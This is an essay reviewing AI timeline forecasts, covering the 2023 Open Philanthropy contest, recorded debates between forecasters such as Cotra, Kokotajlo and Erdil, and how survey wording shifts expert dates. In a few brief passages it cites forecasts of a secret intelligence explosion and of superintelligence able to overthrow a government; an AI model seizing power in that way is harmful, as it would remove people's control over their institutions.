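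There were 135 submissions, and the judges gave one of the two first prizes to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow that used interest rates to assess AI timelines. People who expect AI to make them rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save. If investors expected either outcome soon, long-term real interest rates should be high, and they weren't. In the comments on the results, Matthew Barnett objected that investors might save more if they feared missing out on the gains, which would push rates down. Other readers thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay, arguing that investors' views are at least some evidence because people with a lot of money at stake have a strong incentive to be right.

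The other five winning essays were about risk, and their titles suggest that they mostly argued for less worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the contest had predictably paid only for arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. He added in the comments that the contest was looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's view, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff. But a challenge could also have come from the other side, and Marius Hobbhahn's essay on why Cotra's method should lead to shorter timelines won nothing. Most forecasts have moved toward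 shorter timelines since 2023.

When readers asked whether the contest had changed the judges' minds, Schukraft replied that the winning entries together hadn't moved their views much, but gave no before-and-after estimates. The judges disagreed with some of the winning entries' conclusions, and outsiders don't know which arguments they found persuasive.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other about existential risks. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, but that December it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. This is the clearest case of a large spending decision following a challenge,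 but the money went to more forecasting and isn't evidence that any AI grant changed. The institute later ran a structured dispute between sceptics and worried experts, and its LEAP survey comes closer to the broad panel that Karnofsky wanted in 2016.

Some of the tournament's forecasts have proved inaccurate. A participant in Yudkowsky's discussion pointed out that the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. A funder that had deferred to the superforecasters on training costs would have become less accurate.

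### An entry that put the chance at 0.4%

Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had entered the contest with Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, far below any of the judges' estimates. Their entry won nothing in the 2023 contest, but it would have easily qualified for $1.5 million a year earlier if Beckstead had accepted its argument.

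Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten steps that would have to succeed for AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
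| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the last five bring this down to 0.4%. The low probability given to the step on running costs reduces the total most, but even if that step were certain, the total would be only 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small answer. For example, ten steps at 79% each would come to less than 10%.

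The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that many of the steps weren't separate requirements, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can work with worse robots. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives one in 32 instead of about one in two. Christiano also thought wars and pandemics should count as delays that might still leave time for AGI by 2043.

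Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for the connections. They had estimated their figures for chips and power by assuming a world already on track for AGI, and would have put them much lower otherwise. Their 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and they expected that most wars would not. They also said they were very bullish on AI progress in general and would have given higher odds under a looser definition of AGI.

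Conditional probabilities can account for steps that tend to succeed together, if the forecaster raises the later numbers enough, but they can't fix a list that includes steps that AGI doesn't require. If a breakthrough in algorithms made a huge increase in chip production unnecessary, the 46% for that step should be left out of the calculation, and adjusting for correlation wouldn't remove it unless the forecaster had thought of that possibility. Christiano couldn't supply alternative numbers because he wasn't sure what several of the steps meant.

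Sanders suggested that the two sides differed most on how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI automates research early, it could speed up work on algorithms, robots and chips at once, so those estimates would all be too low. The speed-up at Anthropic that the AI Futures Project calculated in November 2026 is evidence for Christiano's side, though it doesn't show how fast robots or chip factories will follow.

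### Whether people tell a funder what they think

People who want a grant have a reason to agree with the funder. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying in person that the views in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports would decide whether his research institute got money. At the time, Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 30 years away, and Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky thought both figures were badly wrong and asked insiders for evidence that anyone who disagreed with them had ever controlled substantial funding.

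Several people with some knowledge of the organisation replied. A former researcher at a centre it funded agreed that in about 2020 its overall view was a median timeline of 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin, but remembered a staff member refusing to share an opinion because grantees might adopt it. This frustrated the researcher, who had argued that the grantees were far too opinionated to be swayed. Another participant believed that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than those figures suggest.

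A third described a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but didn't want this known, because they feared others would conclude that AI was worth pursuing without also concluding that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, even some of the funder's advisers weren't stating their beliefs publicly, and outsiders would have thought the people around it expected AI later than they did.

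A later report by Davidson implied shorter timelines than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, gathering feedback and checking the results. Slow review seems a better explanation for the delay than suppression by the funder, but an important challenge to the 30-year median still took more than a year to reach the public.

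### Whether better timelines would change decisions

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most capable models. In 2025, Elmore argued that most work on timelines wasn't worth the attention, because the danger was already close enough to act on and plans that depended on each new forecast were too fragile. Elmore had seen people drop promising projects whose impact would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turned out to be worse. As with Ord's five-year book, a slower project can still be worth starting, and some of its benefits may come before it is finished.

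One critic agreed that people should plan around a whole distribution rather than a median, but thought narrowing the uncertainty would still be very useful. Most people with power over AI, including in governments, don't expect dramatic changes within ten years, and forecasts with evidence behind them had already got some of them to pay attention. Elmore answered that forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble over dates, and that officials would be easier to persuade once the public was worried. The critic replied that a specific forecast can also make the future seem less inevitable, and that some models give later dates than people hear from AI companies. The critic was less sure that timelines deserved their current share of money and talent.

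The former grantee in Yudkowsky's discussion argued that shorter timelines probably wouldn't have changed Open Philanthropy's technical research grants much, because the people choosing projects already focused on scenarios where AI comes soon, which they thought were easier to influence. In 2016, though, Open Philanthropy had used Karnofsky's 10% estimate to help decide how high a priority AI should be in the first place, and the Future Fund said in 2022 that it could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars if it found out it was wrong. A new estimate is likely to matter more to a funder still deciding whether to enter the field than to one that has already built its programme around AI coming soon.

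## What recorded debates between people with opposed estimates reveal

Experts interviewed separately don't have to answer one another, and two of them can have quite different events in mind without finding out. In a recorded debate, a moderator can make sure both sides are forecasting the same event and ask each what evidence would change their mind. The debaters can also question each other on details, such as why an obstacle should take 30 years to overcome rather than three.

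### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

In November 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, brought Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together for a three-hour written dialogue. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. They agreed to forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs people were then doing fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

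They also gave dates for a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use, but soon set that question aside. Erdil generally distrusted arguments for such extreme conclusions, and nobody was sure how to settle whether he was right to. His distrust also affected his estimate for remote jobs, so the debate left part of the gap between their estimates unexplored.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from the approach of Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed for training was lower by a few factors of ten. Cotra thought that language models were still poor at learning new things from a few examples and failed too easily on unusual inputs, so they would need more scale and tinkering. Kokotajlo agreed about the weaknesses but expected them to shrink within a few years.

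For the next three or four years, companies could scale up quickly just by spending more, but after that they would have to wait for new chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that the agreed event would happen before then, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen in that period as if it won't. Cotra said that such a small difference is hard to argue about, because almost anything one person has noticed and the other hasn't could account for it.

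Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed more clearly about delays. Hofstadter's law is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought it applied to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not to extrapolated trends. For example, people don't halve the slope of a graph of solar power because projects run late. He could imagine AGI arriving in 2025, and doubling the wait gave him 2027, but he saw no reason to add another 15 years. Erdil thought that delays should normally multiply the expected wait, so that a ten-year wait might double to 20 years rather than grow by three years to 13.

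Erdil also agreed with the others more than his long median suggests. He gave a 50% chance that the kind of model Cotra and Kokotajlo used captured most of what mattered, in which case his dates would be about the same as Cotra's. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Taken literally, this implies at least a 25% chance of AGI by about 2037, even though his median was around 2065. When the others asked why the wait should be decades rather than three years or 300, he said he was essentially giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition.

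Erdil and Cotra's most useful exchange was about transfer, the ability to apply what you learned in one setting to a very different one. For example, human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. Neither expected AI to gain this ability within a few years. Erdil saw this as a major reason to expect slow progress, while Cotra thought companies could do without transfer by training AI directly on machine learning research. Separate interviews might have recorded their agreement that AI lacked transfer without showing that only Erdil thought this would hold AI back for decades.

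### How far each milestone would move them

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario that ended in superintelligence in late 2026. He wanted to know how the others would react if it started to come true, though he didn't think it was the most likely future. Each gave a probability for AGI by 2027 at every stage.

| If events had followed the scenario as far as | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
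| The day of the dialogue | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model that can use a mouse and keyboard (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| A popular general assistant that works on its own (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A bigger model that plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| An AI co-worker that doubles laboratory researchers' productivity (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
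| AI doing basically all the research at its own company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would have treated these events as roughly equally strong evidence. Between the day of the dialogue and the AI co-worker, Kokotajlo's odds rise by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. Their reactions look much less alike in percentages. Most of the remaining gap between their estimates comes from where they started, which helps explain why people can watch the same progress for years and still disagree.

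Erdil jumped from 30% to 95% because he misunderstood the last stage to mean that AI was running an entire laboratory. A survey would have recorded the 95%, but in the debate another participant pointed out that people might still be managing AI that did only the research. Erdil replied that in that case he would be far below 95% and might not move from 30% at all.

Kokotajlo later ran versions of this exercise with other groups. Participants told him that writing out their own median scenario helped them more than the discussion did. Some of the benefit of a debate may therefore come from having to be specific, which people can also do on their own.

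### Erdil and Barnett on common sense and specialised skill

In early 2025, Erdil and Barnett, who had roughly the longest and shortest timelines at Epoch AI, recorded a conversation. Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15.

Erdil argued that the economy runs mostly on abilities so common that people hardly notice them, such as sticking to a plan, spotting a mistake and adapting to the unexpected. AI had gone from hopeless to excellent at competitive programming within five years, but had improved far less at these everyday skills. He thought evolution could explain why. Chess programs needed a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to get from a club player's level to a world champion's. Human brains are all about the same size, so such a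 wide gap between players suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. It did optimise them for handling objects and coping with everyday situations, which most people do about equally well, so a machine has much more to match. Erdil acknowledged counterexamples and presented this only as a tendency.

He also had examples of AI failing at simple tasks. Anthropic's model Claude spent days stuck in a cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player the way out. In a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who collects failures of language models, a password is in one of several numbered files and opening a file costs a dollar. If any file is empty, every lower-numbered file is too, so the password must be in the last one. Models that excelled at mathematics still paid to open files at random.

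Barnett accepted nearly all of these examples and still expected faster progress. Before language models existed, he wouldn't have predicted that training on text could produce a system able to follow a long, original conversation. Sceptics kept proposing reasoning tests that models failed and later models passed. Erdil replied that new models solve the old puzzles but fail at others that a person would find no harder, so the number of puzzles solved is a poor guide to how many remain.

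Barnett thought the crux was transfer, as it had been in 2023. If skill at mathematics comes with some general good sense, today's odd failures should fade as models improve. If it doesn't, companies will have to train each everyday ability separately, often without suitable data. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (word fragments) showing how to make and carry out plans could easily be enough to fix the problem, so his long timeline depended partly on how hard that data would be to produce. Rapid improvement on tests of independent action would have convinced him, especially if models began to do well at games whose solutions they hadn't read.

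### Common ground between two opposed camps

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* expect it to transform the world within about a decade. Members of both groups attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the two sides revised until they could all sign it.

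In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until roughly the arrival of strong AGI, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all. They thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits and not giving AI control of critical systems, and they all considered a secret intelligence explosion dangerous.

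The remaining disagreements were mostly about the longer term. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They thought strong AGI couldn't be built in a laboratory alone, because it requires feedback from real use, which limits the pace. Kokotajlo's side expected progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. They argued in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that self-improvement, which they expected to begin within two to ten years, would make lists of things AI can't do irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan's guide to AI as Normal Technology has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

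The two sides' agreement about the near term made their dispute harder to settle, because what happened next could fit both forecasts. They planned to work together on measures that could show early which forecast was coming true. Everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Kokotajlo was predicting superintelligence in 2027.

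### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Kokotajlo made that prediction in the debate with Erdil that Patel published on 27 November 2026. Patel had expected a fight and was surprised by how much they agreed. Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Both thought either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that antagonising China would make a treaty harder to reach.

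The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's short-term odds seems to have narrowed since 2023, when Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 were about 16 times Erdil's. In the new debate, their probabilities were 50% and 20%, which makes the ratio of their odds four. Erdil also put his own figure at 10% to 20%, and at 10% the ratio would be nine. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the events and periods differ.

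The changing events also make it hard to follow Erdil's longer-term dates.

| When | Event | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of jobs that were then fully remote | around 2065 |
| Early 2025, with Barnett | AI can do any job that could in principle be remote | about 2055 |
| Early 2025, with Barnett | Economic growth exceeds 5% for a couple of years | about 2060 |
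| April 2025 | AI can do "literally everything" that people can do remotely | around 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |

In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil recalled the 2023 question as being about any job that could be done remotely. That is a harder target than 99% of the jobs people already did remotely, so his move from 40 years to 30 understates how much more optimistic he had become. The April 2025 date comes from Patel's interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. At about the same time, Erdil gave Barnett a date ten years later for almost the same event. A ten-year difference between two of his medians may therefore reflect how he answered on the day rather than a change of mind.

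Patel's summary of the 2026 debate doesn't define full automation. If the term covers only remote work, Erdil's median has moved by about 25 years since 2023, but only five since April 2025. If it includes physical work, the milestone is harder to reach, and his view has shifted more than these figures suggest.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to compare with his earlier statements. In 2023, he said that an AI able to learn an unfamiliar type of video game in about an hour would substantially shorten his timelines. In April 2025, Besiroglu said much the same about AI finishing a new game from the online store Steam that it had never read about. Erdil now expects that by 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam and AI-controlled robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

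### Whether benchmarks show usefulness

The best argument for trusting benchmarks is that some closely resemble the work that matters. Kokotajlo's side accepts a gap between test scores and usefulness, but treats tests such as RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. A model that couldn't do a travel agent's job might still be good enough at research to speed it up. Cotra had similar reasons for shortening her timeline after the 2023 dialogue. AI agents had improved at programming tasks about twice as fast as she expected, and friends were getting real value from handing them tasks of up to an hour.

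On the other side, Erdil and Barnett both pointed out that exams work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who solves short coding puzzles in an interview can usually handle a long project too, but an AI that solves them may not be able to. Erdil said that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was among the best models at competitive programming, while Anthropic's Sonnet models were better at ordinary software engineering. According to Kapoor and colleagues, *Normal Technology* holds that even superhuman scores on tests of fixing software bugs wouldn't show that AI can start replacing software engineers.

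Cotra and Kokotajlo later discussed the contrast between quickly rising benchmark scores and the lack of an AI assistant that could reliably shop or book travel for Cotra. She counted the lack of such an assistant as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave it almost no weight because he had expected useful assistants to appear only a year or two before superintelligence.

Erdil preferred to look at revenue, since customers have little reason to keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. In 2023 he thought a leading company might earn about $30 billion a year within ten years, but by 2025 he expected this to happen by 2028 or 2029. He called this his most informative mistake. Revenue measures present usefulness well, but it would reveal little about a company that kept its best systems for its own research.

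### Whether automated research can outrun its computing power

In 2023, Kokotajlo thought that a remote AI engineer working ten times as fast as a person could speed up OpenAI's improvements to algorithms roughly tenfold, even without extra chips. Recent evidence supports part of this. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises METR's report on Anthropic. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the company's recent acceleration, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Patel adds an argument from mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks that in AI research, as in mathematics, enormous persistence can uncover many easy gains.

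The case against starts with diminishing returns. Erdil mentioned the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 extra soldiers, but ten Napoleons in the same army wouldn't be worth 400,000. A laboratory's experiments would likewise hold back extra researchers, as most of the people Leibowich and colleagues interviewed expected. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress costs more than the last and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

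Another sceptic, Ramez Naam, argued in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. METR's findings two months later undercut that point, although much of the data behind them is private. They don't answer the argument about diminishing returns, since AI could speed up research for a year or two before computing power runs short. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his model. Nobody has seen what happens when a company has far more research talent than computing power, so the results could level off or rise steeply.

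### How many abilities are missing

Besiroglu and Erdil roughly estimated how far AI still had to go by comparing its past gains in ability with the growth in computing power. Over about ten years, companies increased the computing power used to train leading models at least a billionfold, and AI became good at complex games, then language, then reasoning, or about one major ability for each thousandfold increase. Besiroglu and Erdil thought computing power could grow another 1,000- to 10,000-fold before the cost took up a large share of world output. If the pattern held, AI would gain one more major ability before that growth had to slow. If it still lacks several, such as independent action and coherence over long periods, the last of them could take decades.

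This argument depends heavily on how you count the remaining abilities. Barnett suggested that only two or three might be left. Erdil replied that people had repeatedly thought AI was one or two steps away, then noticed another obstacle once it had overcome the first. Patel instead objected that turning a trained language model into a chatbot, or later into a reasoning model, had needed only around 1% more computing power, so the remaining abilities might need just as little. Besiroglu answered that those steps look easy only because years of work had already produced the models, chips and data they depended on.

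Kokotajlo accepts that current systems have serious limitations, including needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects these to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated AI research. The number of missing abilities then matters much less, provided that AI can automate research without them. Erdil argued in 2025 that it can't, because a good researcher needs long-term coherence and independence as much as skill at solving well-defined problems. The two sides therefore disagree most about the order in which abilities will arrive.

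### How quickly people would adopt it

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts AI adoption separately from AGI. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs and gives 2034 as his median date. He then estimates how long after that it will take for AI to actually do half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten.

Slow adoption has historical precedent. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and regulation can add delay. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to follow the path of earlier technologies, limited more by adoption than by capability. In 2023 Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of productive people would take a few years, and possibly a decade, to transform the economy.

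An AI as capable as a skilled worker could do much of the work of adoption itself. It could connect itself to a firm's computers, handle security and train the staff, tasks that slowed the spread of PCs. AI companies can also use their own systems long before other firms do. Alexander gives AI about an even chance of surpassing the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of AGI, so he thinks it will probably do so before ordinary firms have finished adopting human-level systems.

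Adoption should hardly affect a forecast of when AI *could* replace remote workers, but it matters a great deal for a forecast of economic growth. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30% a year. His median estimate for growth that fast was therefore 20 years or more, compared with 10 to 15 years for AI that capable.

### What a few public figures can't represent

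Erdil took part in four of these exchanges and Kokotajlo in three, so a crux may keep coming up because it matters to them in particular. The participants also influence one another. In 2023 Cotra gave particular weight to the views of the researcher Carl Shulman, and a little over a year later she said she deferred heavily to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Agreement between two people who follow the same colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

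Moderators usually invite people who have already thought a lot about AI timelines and have something definite to say. In September, Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that he had brought together some of the most insightful researchers he knew at relatively open companies. He had also invested in Mechanize, as he disclosed when he interviewed its founders. Some academics in the study by Field and colleagues had given self-improvement little thought. They wouldn't be obvious guests for such a debate, and nobody can tell from a debate how common such academics are.

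Experts outside a debate can hold more extreme views than either debater. Barnett represented the short-timeline side at Epoch AI but considered himself more conservative than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Eleven days before Patel published the latest debate, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to still outperform AI at many jobs in 50 years, a far more sceptical view than Erdil's median of 2040.

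People inside AI companies also can't say everything they know. During the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo hesitated to describe promising ways around the limits of current algorithms. He suggested that someone with no secrets to keep should sketch what a leading laboratory might build by 2030. If his confidence rested partly on those details, Cotra and Erdil couldn't examine them.

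## How expert surveys ask for dates, and how wording changes the answer

To find out how common the debaters' views are, researchers have to ask a large group, chosen by a clear rule, the same questions. Four times since 2016, AI Impacts has sent a questionnaire to thousands of people who publish at AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a panel of a few hundred experts for LEAP and sends them new questions roughly every month. In both projects, the dates experts give depend heavily on the question's wording.

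### Writing to every conference author

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people. The 2022 survey had covered only two of the six. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Katja Grace's team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. About 15% of those contacted (2,778 people) took part, and the questions took them around 15 minutes.

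That response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. It matters more whether the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. Grace's team looked up details of many non-respondents and found that women had replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84% of it. The Asian-educated group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late.

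Checks like these can't detect differences in opinion between people with the same background. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it described the topic as the future of AI progress. Researchers who enjoy thinking about that subject may have been more likely to reply, and they may also have unusual timelines.

AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which left room to try several wordings of the same question. Because the wordings were assigned at random, a large gap between the answers must come from the wording, not from differences between the groups.

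### Asking the same panel again

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited more selectively, choosing prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Of the 339 experts on the panel at the time of the first report, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry and 68 were economists. LEAP's "median expert" therefore represents a different group from the median AI researcher in Grace's surveys. LEAP also puts its questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

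LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote rationales that averaged 92 words. The institute plans to score their forecasts, which gives the experts a reason to be careful, but only a weak one when a question might not resolve until 2100.

The main advantage of a panel is that researchers can track how the same people's answers change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Across the two groups, 264 people answered both times, compared with 399 on the original panel, so the comparison leaves out many people.

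AI Impacts invites a new set of authors to each survey, so a change between surveys could partly reflect who replied. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the number of publication venues from which the survey drew authors rose from two to six. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the new venues probably didn't cause the shift.

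### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

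An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues explain in their RAND review that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That would be a good reason for a later date if respondents had been asked about adoption, but both versions of the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the one about occupations asked only whether machines *could* do the work. Some respondents may still have been thinking about adoption.

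Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first had to give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference seems more likely to matter, because fear of disruption would have to be extremely strong to add 69 years by itself. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate has a concrete obstacle in mind, while "every task" is easy to read as a general statement about very capable AI.

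Respondents probably don't work out their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the dates they expect for individual tasks. Between 2016 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey moved later.

Readers of news coverage are unlikely to know that a question's wording changes the answer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found evidence that other people had reported the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than the date for the automation of occupations, although Grace's team gave the two equal prominence.

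### A year for each probability, or a probability for each year

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It asked half of the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (fixed probabilities), and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed dates). Someone with a clear timeline in mind should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

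Adamczewski's reanalysis includes the median answer to each question before any statistical processing.

| Question in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (50 for occupations) | 50% | 10% |

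For HLMI, respondents who supplied dates put a 10% chance five years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. Those who supplied probabilities reached the same levels at 10 and 40 years, twice as far away. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away when respondents supplied dates and 34 when they supplied probabilities. The published headline date for 2023, 2047, combines the two formats. The first alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057.

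Wording also changed the answers to questions about a single job. When asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. When others were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible cause is that each format makes different answers easy to give. A person who thinks full automation is very far off can write 0% for the next ten years, and at least half of those asked did so. In the other format, the same person has to name a year for a 10% chance, and 40 years may feel like a long time. The years in the question could also suggest what range is reasonable. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't limited to one sample.

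Many people also find it hard to express small chances as numbers. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimated probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when they answered as "1 in X".

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them, then assumed that progress would continue at the same average rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. The direct questions gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for all occupations, so this result supports the earlier date, although reaching human level in one research area is easier than doing every task.

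### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published median date is the year when this average reaches 50%, which may not be close to any date a respondent gave.

The choice of average can change the result greatly. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 1%, 2%, 60% and 97%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 2%. Real answers about occupations look rather like this. For 2040 and 2060, Adamczewski found that a large majority gave very low probabilities while a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, one cluster was near zero and another near certainty. The whole group's date of 2116 reflects the balance between these two camps, and few people in either would give it as their own estimate.

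Adamczewski used medians instead of means and merged the questions about tasks and occupations into a single estimate. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, and its estimate for occupations didn't reach 80% until 2843.

The argument for merging the two headline dates is that people can otherwise quote whichever they prefer. Adamczewski was moderately confident that merging was an improvement, but had very little confidence that medians were better than means. However, a combined date hides the contradiction between the two sets of answers. If one group misunderstood its question, averaging its answers with the others keeps part of the error.

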